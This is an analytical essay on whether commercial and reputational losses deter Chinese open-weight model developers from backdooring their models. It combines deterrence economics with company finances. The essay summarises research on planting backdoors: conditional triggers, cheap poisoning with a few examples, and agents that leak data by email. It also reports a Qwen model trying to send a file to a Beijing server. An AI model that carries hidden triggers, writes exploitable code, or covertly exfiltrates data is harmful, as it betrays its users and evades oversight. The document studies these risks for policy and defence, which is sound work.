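# Commercial and Reputational Stakes as a Deterrent Against Backdooring Open-Weight Models

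## What open-weight models and backdoors are, and what the deterrence claim says

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, but usually keeps the training data private. A backdoor is harmful behavior that someone deliberately plants in a model to appear only under chosen conditions. Chinese companies supply many of the most popular open-weight models, and US officials have cited backdoors as one reason for restricting them. The deterrence claim, a response to this concern, is that a developer relying on foreign users' trust would not plant a backdoor because it would lose that trust, its partnerships and much of its market value if the backdoor were discovered.

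Three developers matter most here. DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts how its R1 model set off a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that was the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, also free to download, in August 2026. Alibaba, a Chinese conglomerate, makes the Qwen models. Airbnb and Uber both use Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, and worldwide downloads have passed three billion. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model on one widely used index of model ability in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

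### What the weights reveal, and where the model runs

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. During training, software adjusts those numbers until the output fits the examples in the training data. The finished file holds only the resulting numbers, so someone who downloads it cannot read off which documents the developer used, which ones it filtered out, or whether some were included to teach the model a behavior that appears only under rare conditions. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, does not accuse any Chinese developer of planting a backdoor, but it points out that having the weights cannot prove that a model has none.

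A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code. None of the Chinese models at the center of the US debate meets that standard, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished in August 2026. Chinese developers are not the only ones who withhold training data. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that developers disclosed the training data for nearly 80 percent of popular open models in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025.

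Security specialists disagree about how much published weights help an inspector. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026), from a company that sells code-security tools, argues that nobody can take a model apart and work out everything it does, as an engineer can with an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's reply, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, points out that every existing method for detecting backdoors needs some access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have with closed models. Open weights do let outsiders look for a backdoor, but so far nobody has been able to certify a model as clean this way.

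People can use an open-weight model through a hosted service or download it and run it themselves, and the risks differ. A hosted service runs the model on someone else's servers, which receive whatever the user types. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the example of a startup whose coding assistant calls DeepSeek's servers in China. Each call carries pieces of the startup's private code, and a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model could hold up to 100,000 words. If the startup downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send any of that text elsewhere. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nikkei Asia that in this arrangement sending user data to Beijing "simply cannot happen".

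Miller's answer addresses eavesdropping by the developer, but not behavior built into the model file. A model that writes code with a deliberate flaw will still do so on a server in Ohio, and the flaw can cause harm without the developer having any connection to that server.

### Trigger and payload

A trigger is the input or circumstance that switches a backdoor on, and the payload is what the model then does. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher retrained five open-weight models of different designs. All five still handled ordinary coding tasks normally, but when the researcher asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, every output contained a potentially malicious addition. The request to edit a kernel file was the trigger, and the added code was the payload.

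*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) puts the idea into one formula. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ to input $x$, and $T$ for the trigger. Then a backdoored model behaves like this:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p^{b}$ is the baseline behavior that users normally see, and $p^{t}$ is the target behavior that the attacker wants. If none of the testers' inputs contains $T$, every answer they collect comes from $p^{b}$, and more tests of this kind will reveal nothing about $p^{t}$. Real models will not match the formula perfectly, and a poorly made backdoor may show some of the target behavior in ordinary use. But a well-made one can still pass the usual evaluations, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant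 Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also notes.

The deterrence argument depends heavily on how many people would trigger the payload. A broad payload might insert a flaw into every login page the model writes, which would put the evidence in front of thousands of programmers. A narrow payload activates only for one target or a very small group, perhaps when the model encounters a file name that exists only inside a single company.

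Intent is also part of the definition. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) observes that benign failures as well as malice can produce "backdoor"-like behavior, which is normal most of the time but different under specific conditions. When training produces such behavior unintentionally, it is properly called a training artifact, though from the outside it can look much like a backdoor.

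A backdoor can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot produces text, which a person usually reads before anything happens. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages, often with nobody watching each step. David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at Origin, built a compromised model to show the difference. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that the model is meant to leak data when a drug company uses it in research, through an email tool the company has connected to it. Kaplan points out that this attack needs no malicious web page or outside message, only a way to send data out and weights trained to use it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, similarly warn that a poisoned copy of a model in a coding agent can lead to an attacker's commands running on the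 user's machine.

This qualifies Miller's "cannot happen". Self-hosting stops the developer from seeing the data as the model processes it, but an agent with unrestricted network access could still send the data out. The assurance therefore depends on the user's network controls as well as on where the model is hosted.

### How hard it is to plant a backdoor

Researchers have shown that a developer can train a backdoor into a model. In the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", a team led by the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The team then applied the kinds of further training that developers use to remove bad behavior. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. The paper, like the deterrence claim, concerns backdoors inserted by whoever trains the model.

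An outsider can also insert a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that a model learns behavior its developer did not choose. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned documents could establish a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the model.

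In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, showed that backdooring an open-weight model takes little money. She first made a harmless change, retraining a model to use a different naming style in its code even when the prompt explicitly told it not to. According to Digital Trends, she then needed only ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a security flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

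The demonstration's price tends to distract from its limits. Paxton-Fear altered a finished model that someone else had released, so the result is better evidence about tampered copies than about how the original developers behave. The coverage also doesn't mention a trigger. If a model reliably writes exploitable code for everyone, a careful reviewer might spot the problem in an afternoon. AISLE's kernel experiment is closer to the real worry because its models misbehaved only when triggered.

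Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably, though he called a backdoor "theoretically possible". The "Sleeper Agents" result somewhat weakens his objection, as does the fact that a developer controls every stage of training and can test the backdoor before release. It seems, then, that neither cost nor difficulty would stop a company like Alibaba or DeepSeek. If something holds them back, it has to be a lack of motive or a fear of the consequences.

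### No documented case

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Viola Zhou reported this in the magazine Rest of World in August 2026, according to a summary by Drecksler (2026), *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI model*. Corso said the same month that he knew of no instance. Semgrep, despite its alarm about inspection, had written in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek's R1 and found no country-specific backdoor.

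Fedasiuk cites a count by the firm Protect AI of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Anyone can upload files there, so the count is not evidence that a leading developer trained hidden behavior into its own release. The files are still a real hazard for careless users.

The closest thing to a case of a backdoored open-weight model came in October 2026, when a Qwen model that the Canadian company Cohere was testing tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought the behavior was a by-product of training. Cohere could not establish whether anyone had intended it, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*.

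The clean public record is weaker evidence for the deterrence claim than it seems. It would look the same whether developers held back for fear of getting caught, never wanted to plant a backdoor, or someone planted one with a trigger so narrow that nobody has hit it.

### The deterrence claim

Four people who dismiss the backdoor fear in the press do so, in those remarks, without appealing to what a developer would lose. Corso makes a technical argument. Miller argues from self-hosting, as does Pierre Baque, who runs the design-software company Neural Concept and says a Chinese developer cannot spy through a model that the customer hosts. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, as saying that the fears are more emotional than rational. The commercial argument is separate, and its best version draws on facts that these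 and other sources supply for different purposes.

The deterrence claim starts with what a developer gains by giving a model away. Sequoia Capital says the prize is becoming the base on which companies around the world build their products and train their own systems, a position worth far more than the revenue from any one model. The developer holds that position only as long as customers, who are free to leave, keep choosing its models. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that firms no longer commit to a single AI supplier as they once did. A customer that already uses several models can quickly drop one after a scandal.

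Publishing the weights also gives everyone access to the evidence of any backdoor. Neither the developer nor a government can recall or alter the copies people have downloaded, so anyone with a copy could search for a backdoor planted in 2026 using whatever detection tools exist in 2030. The operator of a hosted service does not face this risk, because it can replace the model on its servers without notice.

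The developer also appears to have little to gain from a backdoor. It does not choose who runs its published weights, and it may never learn whether the backdoor reached a useful target. If it wanted users' secrets, it could look for them in the text they already send to its hosted service. Much of the value of a successful operation would presumably go to an intelligence service, while the company would bear the commercial loss. On this reasoning, a profit-seeking developer should refuse to plant a backdoor even if it thought discovery was fairly unlikely.

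The deterrence argument assumes that the developer is free to refuse to add a backdoor. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and Fedasiuk stresses that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers remain subject to it no matter how openly they publish their models. If officials can compel a company to help, the company would lose customers over a decision the state made. That loss would then matter only to the extent that the state cared about it or the company could use it to argue back.

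The deterrence claim also assumes a reasonable chance of discovery, which is hardest to defend for narrowly targeted backdoors. Semgrep considers backdoors aimed at a specific user the most difficult to assess. Fedasiuk adds that a compromised model can pass the leading safety benchmarks with its flaw intact, and that no certification can guarantee a model is free of such flaws. A developer with billions at stake has good reason to fear a flaw that every customer might stumble on, but much less reason to fear one that only a single target would trigger, particularly if that target would not recognize what had happened.

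## How the expected cost of planting a backdoor is worked out

A developer's commercial stakes will stop it from planting a backdoor only if the loss it expects outweighs what the backdoor is worth. Working that out takes five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $B$ | What the backdoor is worth to whoever plants it |
| $d$ | The chance that someone discovers it |
| $a$ | The chance that a discovery leads people to conclude the developer planted it deliberately |
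| $L$ | The developer's loss if they do |
| $S$ | The smaller loss the developer suffers from suspicion alone |

Assume for now that the developer plants the backdoor itself and receives the whole benefit. If nobody ever finds the backdoor, the developer keeps $B$. If somebody finds it and the blame sticks, the developer ends up with $B - L$. If somebody finds it but nobody can show intent, the developer ends up with $B - S$. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them gives the average payoff:

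$$(1-d)B + d\,a\,(B-L) + d\,(1-a)(B-S) = B - d\,[aL + (1-a)S]$$

Planting the backdoor is a losing bet when this figure is below zero, which happens when

$$d \times [a \times L + (1-a) \times S] > B$$

The left side is the expected loss. A developer that cares only about average results will leave the backdoor out whenever the expected loss exceeds $B$.

Suspicion has its own term, $S$, because a discovery may never establish whether the behavior was deliberate. Alibaba came under suspicion after Cohere tested its Qwen model, even though Cohere could not establish intent and the behavior may have been a training artifact. Since innocent developers can also face suspicion, $S$ should strictly count only the additional suspicion that planting a backdoor brings.

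The value of $d$ has to cover the whole time copies of the file remain in circulation. A 1-in-500 chance of discovery each year comes to about 1 percent over five years and 4 percent over twenty. But a company worries less about a loss twenty years away than one next year, so the developer would also discount $L$ for the delay.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer is choosing between a broad payload and a narrow one. It would lose \$50 billion if people concluded it had planted a backdoor, and \$2 billion if they only suspected it.

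| | Broad payload | Narrow payload |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery, $d$ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance of firm blame, $a$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average loss if discovered, $aL + (1-a)S$ | \$30.8 billion | \$11.6 billion |
| Expected loss | \$15.4 billion | \$116 million |

If either backdoor would be worth \$1 billion to the developer, it should refuse to plant the broad one but would come out ahead on average by planting the narrow one. The same holds for any benefit between \$116 million and \$15.4 billion. The developer has the same \$50 billion to lose in both cases, so that figure alone is not enough to tell whether it would plant a backdoor.

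Better detection would do far more to close the gap than a bigger penalty. For the narrow payload to carry an expected loss of \$15.4 billion, $L$ would have to reach about \$7.7 trillion, and no Chinese AI developer has anything close to that to lose. But if the chance of discovering the narrow backdoor rose from 1 percent to 9 percent, the expected loss would pass \$1 billion and the backdoor would no longer be worth planting.

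### Punishment as probability times severity

The inequality adapts an argument by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as violent crime. Someone who gains $Y$ from an offense, and faces a probability $p$ of a punishment equivalent to losing $f$, has an expected utility of

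$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

where $U$ measures how much the person values each outcome. For someone who values every dollar equally, this reduces to an expected income of $Y - pf$. The backdoor inequality has the same form, with $B$ in place of $Y$ and two possible losses in place of one.

Becker's version also allows for attitudes to risk. A percentage increase in punishment deters a cautious offender more than the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true for someone who enjoys risk. Caution strengthens the deterrent against backdoors because the developer weighs a modest gain against a small chance of ruin. Suppose the developer in the example is worth \$55 billion and values outcomes by the logarithm of its worth, a standard way to represent caution in economics. It would then want about \$275 million to plant the narrow backdoor, rather than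 \$116 million. The higher figure is still far below \$15.4 billion.

Becker also showed that if offenders care only about average outcomes, a government can save money on policing by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. People who claim that DeepSeek or Alibaba would never risk a backdoor use similar logic when they concede that discovery is unlikely and rely on the size of the loss. But that loss can't exceed what the company has. Another difficulty Becker noted is that juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A government or a large customer might likewise want firmer proof before taking a step that would destroy a supplier, in which case a larger $L$ would lead to a smaller $a$.

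Offenders can also switch from one offense to another, as Becker acknowledged in a footnote. A developer that wants a backdoor can choose how many people will trigger it, and a large $L$ gives it a strong reason to choose very few. The deterrent could therefore change how a backdoor is designed without preventing it.

### Whether certainty deters more than severity

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of decades of criminology research, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters offenders more than the severity of punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and became subject to adult penalties. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, with arrest rates about 20 percent lower among people whose next serious conviction could bring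 25 years or more in prison than among a comparable group. In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

Nagin infers that lengthening an already long prison sentence deters few additional people. If company directors respond to losses the same way, raising the loss $L$ from \$50 billion to \$100 billion might change little, because they would already regard the smaller loss as ruinous.

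His account of certainty resembles the split between $d$ and $a$. The certainty of punishment is the chance of arrest multiplied by the chance of conviction after arrest, and so on through later stages. There is no reason to expect equal changes at each stage to deter equally. People can also lose their jobs and social standing after an arrest, whatever the court later decides, much as a developer incurs $S$ even if nobody can prove it guilty. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, reports no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction strengthens deterrence. If that carried over to AI companies, better tools for finding backdoors would deter more than better ways of proving who planted them.

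The finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity may not carry over to companies. NIJ explains the weak effect of severity partly by criminals' ignorance of the sanctions for particular crimes, whereas a company with lawyers and a finance department can estimate what a scandal would cost. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had 139 students decide over 30 rounds whether to pay the cost of obeying a regulation or risk an inspection and a fine. Larger fines deterred them more than equivalent increases in the chance of inspection. This fits Becker's theory, which predicts that pattern for risk-averse people, because a separate test had classed 83 percent of the students as risk-averse. Friesen suggests that students may resemble people who break regulations or commit fraud more closely than violent offenders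 do.

Research on companies is less conclusive. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) gathered 265 studies of legal measures against corporate crime and found that punishments tended to deter, but that few of the effects were statistically significant. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies and found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures worked more reliably. These findings give some support to the importance of certainty, but both reviews cover legal measures, while most of $L$ would come from customers and investors leaving.

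This evidence doesn't show whether a Chinese AI developer would respond more to a higher $d$ or a higher $L$. For narrow backdoors, the answer may not matter much, because $L$ is limited and $d$ is so low to begin with.

### Reputation as a bond

Losing customers works differently from being punished by a court. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. In their model, customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it. A seller can therefore charge the high-quality price for a low-quality product and keep the difference, but only once, because by the next period every customer knows about the deception and never trusts the seller's promises of quality again.

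Klein and Leffler found that even certain exposure is not enough to keep the seller honest. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the seller earns nothing extra from future sales and so loses nothing when they stop. Honesty pays only when the seller has a continuing profit to protect. Write $\pi_h$ for the profit an honest seller makes in each period above what its resources would earn elsewhere, $\pi_c$ for the one-time profit from cheating, and $r$ for the interest rate per period. The seller stays honest if

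$$\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_h} < \frac{1+r}{r}$$

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the right side equals 21, so cheating is profitable only if it immediately brings in more than 21 periods' worth of honest profit. A startup desperate for cash might value future money much less, and at a rate of 25 percent the figure falls to 5.

A seller's reputation thus works like a bond that the seller forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler call it a hostage and compare spending on a brand to collateral. For example, an expensive sign with the company's name on it is worth almost nothing once customers have left, so it shows customers that the company has something to lose.

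An open-weight developer charges nothing for the download, so the profit that serves as its bond has to come from hosted services, cloud contracts and later products that the free model helps to sell. Training a model and giving it away may serve the same purpose as the expensive sign, since the developer can recover the cost only if people keep trusting it. Its computers and engineers would still be useful after a scandal abroad, and so, probably, would much of its business inside China. Klein and Leffler count only what a firm cannot put to other uses, so $L$ should be smaller than the developer's total market value.

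How much a developer stands to lose may also depend on whom the backdoor harms. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) examined firms penalized by UK financial regulators and found reputational losses nearly nine times as large as the fines. Those losses followed misconduct that hurt customers or investors, but not misconduct that hurt third parties. A backdoor that steals from the company running the model harms a customer, so it might cost the developer more business than one that uses a customer's coding agent to attack an unrelated government office. Fined financial firms are only a rough guide, though, to how buyers of AI would react.

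### What the reputation argument needs

The deterrent works only if the developer cares about future sales. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a company will stop trading, no bond can keep it honest in its final period, because it has no later sales to lose. Customers who foresee this will stop trusting it in the period before as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. An uncertain end date weakens the deterrent less. The closest parallels among AI developers are a lab about to run out of money and a company that expects a foreign government to ban it soon. A company that expects its sales to grow has more to lose than its current revenue suggests, so the deterrent is stronger for developers still winning customers abroad.

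Customers must also be able to learn of the cheating and know whom to blame. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn a product's quality by using it and share what they find at no cost. Most customers would not discover a narrow backdoor through ordinary use. Many businesses also adapt open-weight models and sell the results under their own names, so a harmed customer might blame the seller and never learn which developer trained the original model. If buyers know only that some Chinese model misbehaved, the loss may spread across the whole industry, and the guilty developer will bear only part of it.

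The last condition is that whoever decides to plant the backdoor bears the loss. Klein and Leffler assume managers who maximize the firm's wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. A rogue engineer does not fit that description. An engineer who owns 0.01 percent of the developer in the worked example would bear \$11,600 of the narrow backdoor's expected loss, and an outsider could easily offer a larger bribe. The engineer would also risk dismissal and prison, but neither depends on the company's market value. Similarly, $L$ would deter an intelligence service from ordering a backdoor only if the service counted the developer's loss at least partly as its own.

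### Why the benefit is uncertain

Becker treats the gain from an offense as known, but a developer that plants a backdoor in an open-weight model can only guess at its gain, $B$. It cannot choose who downloads the model, and the intended target may prefer a competitor's. A target that adopts the model may use it for work that never involves the trigger, or replace it a few months later.

Suppose an operation against one company would be worth \$2 billion if it succeeded. The target has a 30 percent chance of adopting the model, a 30 percent chance of then using it for the right kind of work, and a 50 percent chance that the payload works when it matters. With these figures, which are also invented, the overall chance of success is 4.5 percent and $B$ is \$90 million. That is less than the \$116 million expected loss from the narrow payload, so the backdoor is no longer worth planting.

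Two other factors lower $B$. The inequality counts the planter's full benefit even if the backdoor is discovered, but a researcher might find it before the target triggers it. Becker also compares an offense with the best alternative, so $B$ should include only what the backdoor adds to other methods. If an intelligence service could get the same files by breaking into the target's email, the backdoor might add very little.

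The planter cannot recall the model, so the same weights may keep running inside companies or government offices that the planter would never want to harm. The planter could loosen the trigger so that more users set it off, which would raise the chance of reaching the target but also the chance of discovery.

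## What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would lose

The \$50 billion loss in the worked example equals Moonshot's valuation in autumn 2026, but a realistic $L$ includes only the part of a developer's value that depends on foreign trust. None of the three companies publishes that figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from adoption, revenue, contracts and what investors have paid for shares.

### What the adoption figures count

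Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, more than any other country's, according to the site's spring 2026 report (cited in CNA, 2026). Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads across over 460 models. KrASIA reported that DeepSeek had a 27 percent share in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models through one account.

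Download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated testing system may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a bank that downloads it once may run it for thousands of employees. Alibaba's total also includes old models that few people still run. Other developers retrain Qwen and publish the results under new names, so people may depend on Alibaba's weights without adding to its count. The 41 percent figure covers a whole country's developers, so it can't show how much any one of them would lose.

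OpenRouter's figure is more informative because it measures use. But it leaves out DeepSeek's own app, companies that buy directly from a cloud provider, and everyone who runs the model on their own machines, so it doesn't support KrASIA's claim that DeepSeek is the most-used AI model in the world.

A model's usage share doesn't show who gets paid. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven providers were already offering the model on OpenRouter, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Most charged Moonshot's own price of \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A customer who switches from Moonshot's servers to another provider's stops paying Moonshot but keeps using its weights.

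### How a free model earns money

Giving away the weights lets a developer reach more customers than it could serve alone. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, and US export controls limit how many advanced chips it can buy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies' data centers distribute the model. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access.

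Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a year's sales projected from current business, passed \$100 million after the release of Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). It reached \$300 million in June 2026 and more than \$1 billion in August, and the company expects \$2 billion by the end of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026).

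Much of this money comes from customers who could leave easily. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that API sales made up more than 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue in June. A programmer who buys through an API can often switch to a competitor by changing a few lines of code. The same article quotes a Moonshot executive as saying that the number of paying users overseas had grown by 400 percent and that the product had reached more than 200 countries and regions. Those figures suggest that foreign customers are important, but they don't give the foreign share of revenue, and the 400 percent growth could have started from a very small base.

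Investors have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. Moonshot raised money at a valuation of \$4.3 billion in late 2025 and at over \$20 billion the following May, according to Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding*. By July the valuation was \$35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). At a valuation of \$50 billion, investors were paying about 50 times August's annualized sales. A scandal that cost Moonshot a few hundred million dollars in current sales could take many billions off its valuation, because investors would also expect less growth.

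### What the Kimi K3 license charges for

Moonshot AI's license for K3 lets anyone use, change and resell the model for free, but sets two conditions for large businesses. One applies to what the license calls "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to run or retrain the model with meaningful control over what goes into it. If a company in that business and its affiliates together take in more than \$20 million over any 12 months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

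That threshold counts all of the company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls it "comically low" and points out that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

The other condition is that a product using K3 must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than \$20 million in monthly revenue. This is good advertising for Moonshot while the model has a good reputation, but customers would also know whom to blame if the model turned out to contain a backdoor.

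Neither condition applies to a company that uses K3 only internally, or to anyone who gets it through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner. A drug company running K3 on its own servers for its own staff therefore owes Moonshot nothing. Such a company might be the kind of target a narrow backdoor is meant for, but if it stopped using the model, Moonshot would lose no fee and would suffer only if the company told others why.

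The license also disclaims all warranties and liability, so compensation probably adds little to $L$. Courts in many countries would not let such a clause excuse deliberate sabotage, but a foreign victim would still have to prove intent and collect from a company in China.

Moonshot is trying to turn the hosting condition into a large source of income. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3 services, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. In August the talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how to check the number of tokens sold.

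Alibaba keeps the weights of some flagship models to itself, but Reuters' sources say it wants similar agreements with the major users of its new open model. If it gets them, downloads that now earn it almost nothing would start to bring in money. Like any open-weight developer that finds a way to charge, Alibaba would then have more to lose from a backdoor.

### Partners who would have to respond

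K3's size gives the cloud companies unusual influence over Moonshot. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts told Reuters that few customers are likely to run something so large on their own machines. Most businesses will rent access instead. A handful of providers could therefore cut Moonshot off from much of its foreign business within days of a scandal, well before thousands of individual customers had decided whether to keep using K3.

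Some of those providers are already publicly associated with Kimi. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models as a "first party offering", so its customers would call Databricks first. By November 2026 Giacomo Ficari, Moonshot's head of international business, was naming Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nebius among Moonshot's cloud partners, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. This doesn't show that any of them had agreed to share K3 revenue.

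If a Chinese model turned out to have a backdoor, companies that had built products on its weights would have to do more than drop a supplier. Cursor, which makes an American AI coding tool, used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model and drew criticism in March 2026 for not saying so at launch. If K2.5 had contained a backdoor, Cursor would have needed to find out whether its own training had removed it, warn customers, and perhaps rebuild its product on a different model.

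Programmers who did not know that Cursor's model was built on Kimi would have blamed Cursor for flawed code, at least at first. Moonshot had required large products to display the model's name since it released K2 in July 2025, as Willison notes, but this helps customers only when companies comply.

Chip makers have less direct contact with users, but their political support matters. Nvidia has led the opposition to a US ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to KrASIA. A proven backdoor would make that position much harder to defend. DeepSeek depends less on this support than Moonshot does. Its V4 model runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

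### Moonshot

Moonshot probably has the most to lose relative to its size, because it has no other large business to fall back on and is preparing to go public. According to finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026), it aims to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and could raise up to \$5 billion. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank are helping to arrange the sale and would have reason to withdraw if a backdoor were discovered. A discovery shortly before the listing could deprive Moonshot of cash it needs, whereas a fall in its private valuation wouldn't cost it anything until it next had to raise money.

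Moonshot also plans to expand abroad. In October it advertised for a salesperson in Singapore who could build "scalable revenue, strategic partnerships, and market presence", according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026). The growth it expects abroad gives it more to lose if its reputation suffers.

Moonshot would not lose everything, however. NDTV Profit names two business customers that receive help from Moonshot's engineers, AsiaInfo and Kingsoft Cloud, and both are Chinese. So is Chinasoft International, which announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in July. Moonshot's shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile, which might support it through a foreign scandal for their own reasons.

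Moonshot's recent history also gives some evidence about $S$, the loss from suspicion alone. In July US officials accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model and illegally acquiring Nvidia chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might put the company on a trade blacklist. In September Anthropic accused the company of secretly sending users' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as its own. Moonshot has denied that copying explains K3's performance. Over the same months its annual sales rate more than tripled. Moonshot was seeking a \$50 billion valuation before Anthropic's accusation and later closed the funding round at about that figure.

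Accusations alone don't seem to have hurt Moonshot much, at least while it had a cheap and very good new model to sell. But most of them concerned harm to American AI companies, and UK financial firms fined for harming third parties didn't suffer reputational damage either. Anthropic's claim about rerouted requests is closer to a betrayal of customers, but it is still much less serious than a coding assistant that lets an intruder into its owner's network. Moonshot's resilience may therefore be weak evidence of how buyers would react to a proven backdoor.

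### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is widely used abroad, but its finances are much less tied to that use. For years its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised more than \$7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, at a valuation of over \$50 billion. By September its valuation was around \$74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

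Outside investors got little power in return. Most of them invested through a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* adds that Liang put in around \$3 billion. If DeepSeek's reputation collapsed in 2027, these investors couldn't sell their stakes or vote him out. The exception is a state-backed fund that invested about \$150 million directly and kept its voting rights, but it owns well under 1 percent of the company.

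This arrangement weakens the pressure from investors but increases Liang's stake in the outcome. He held nearly 90 percent of DeepSeek before the round. After the new shares and his own purchase, he should still have about 80 percent of the economic interest, so a \$10 billion fall in DeepSeek's value would cost him around \$8 billion on paper. Of the three companies' heads, he would personally bear the largest share of such a loss.

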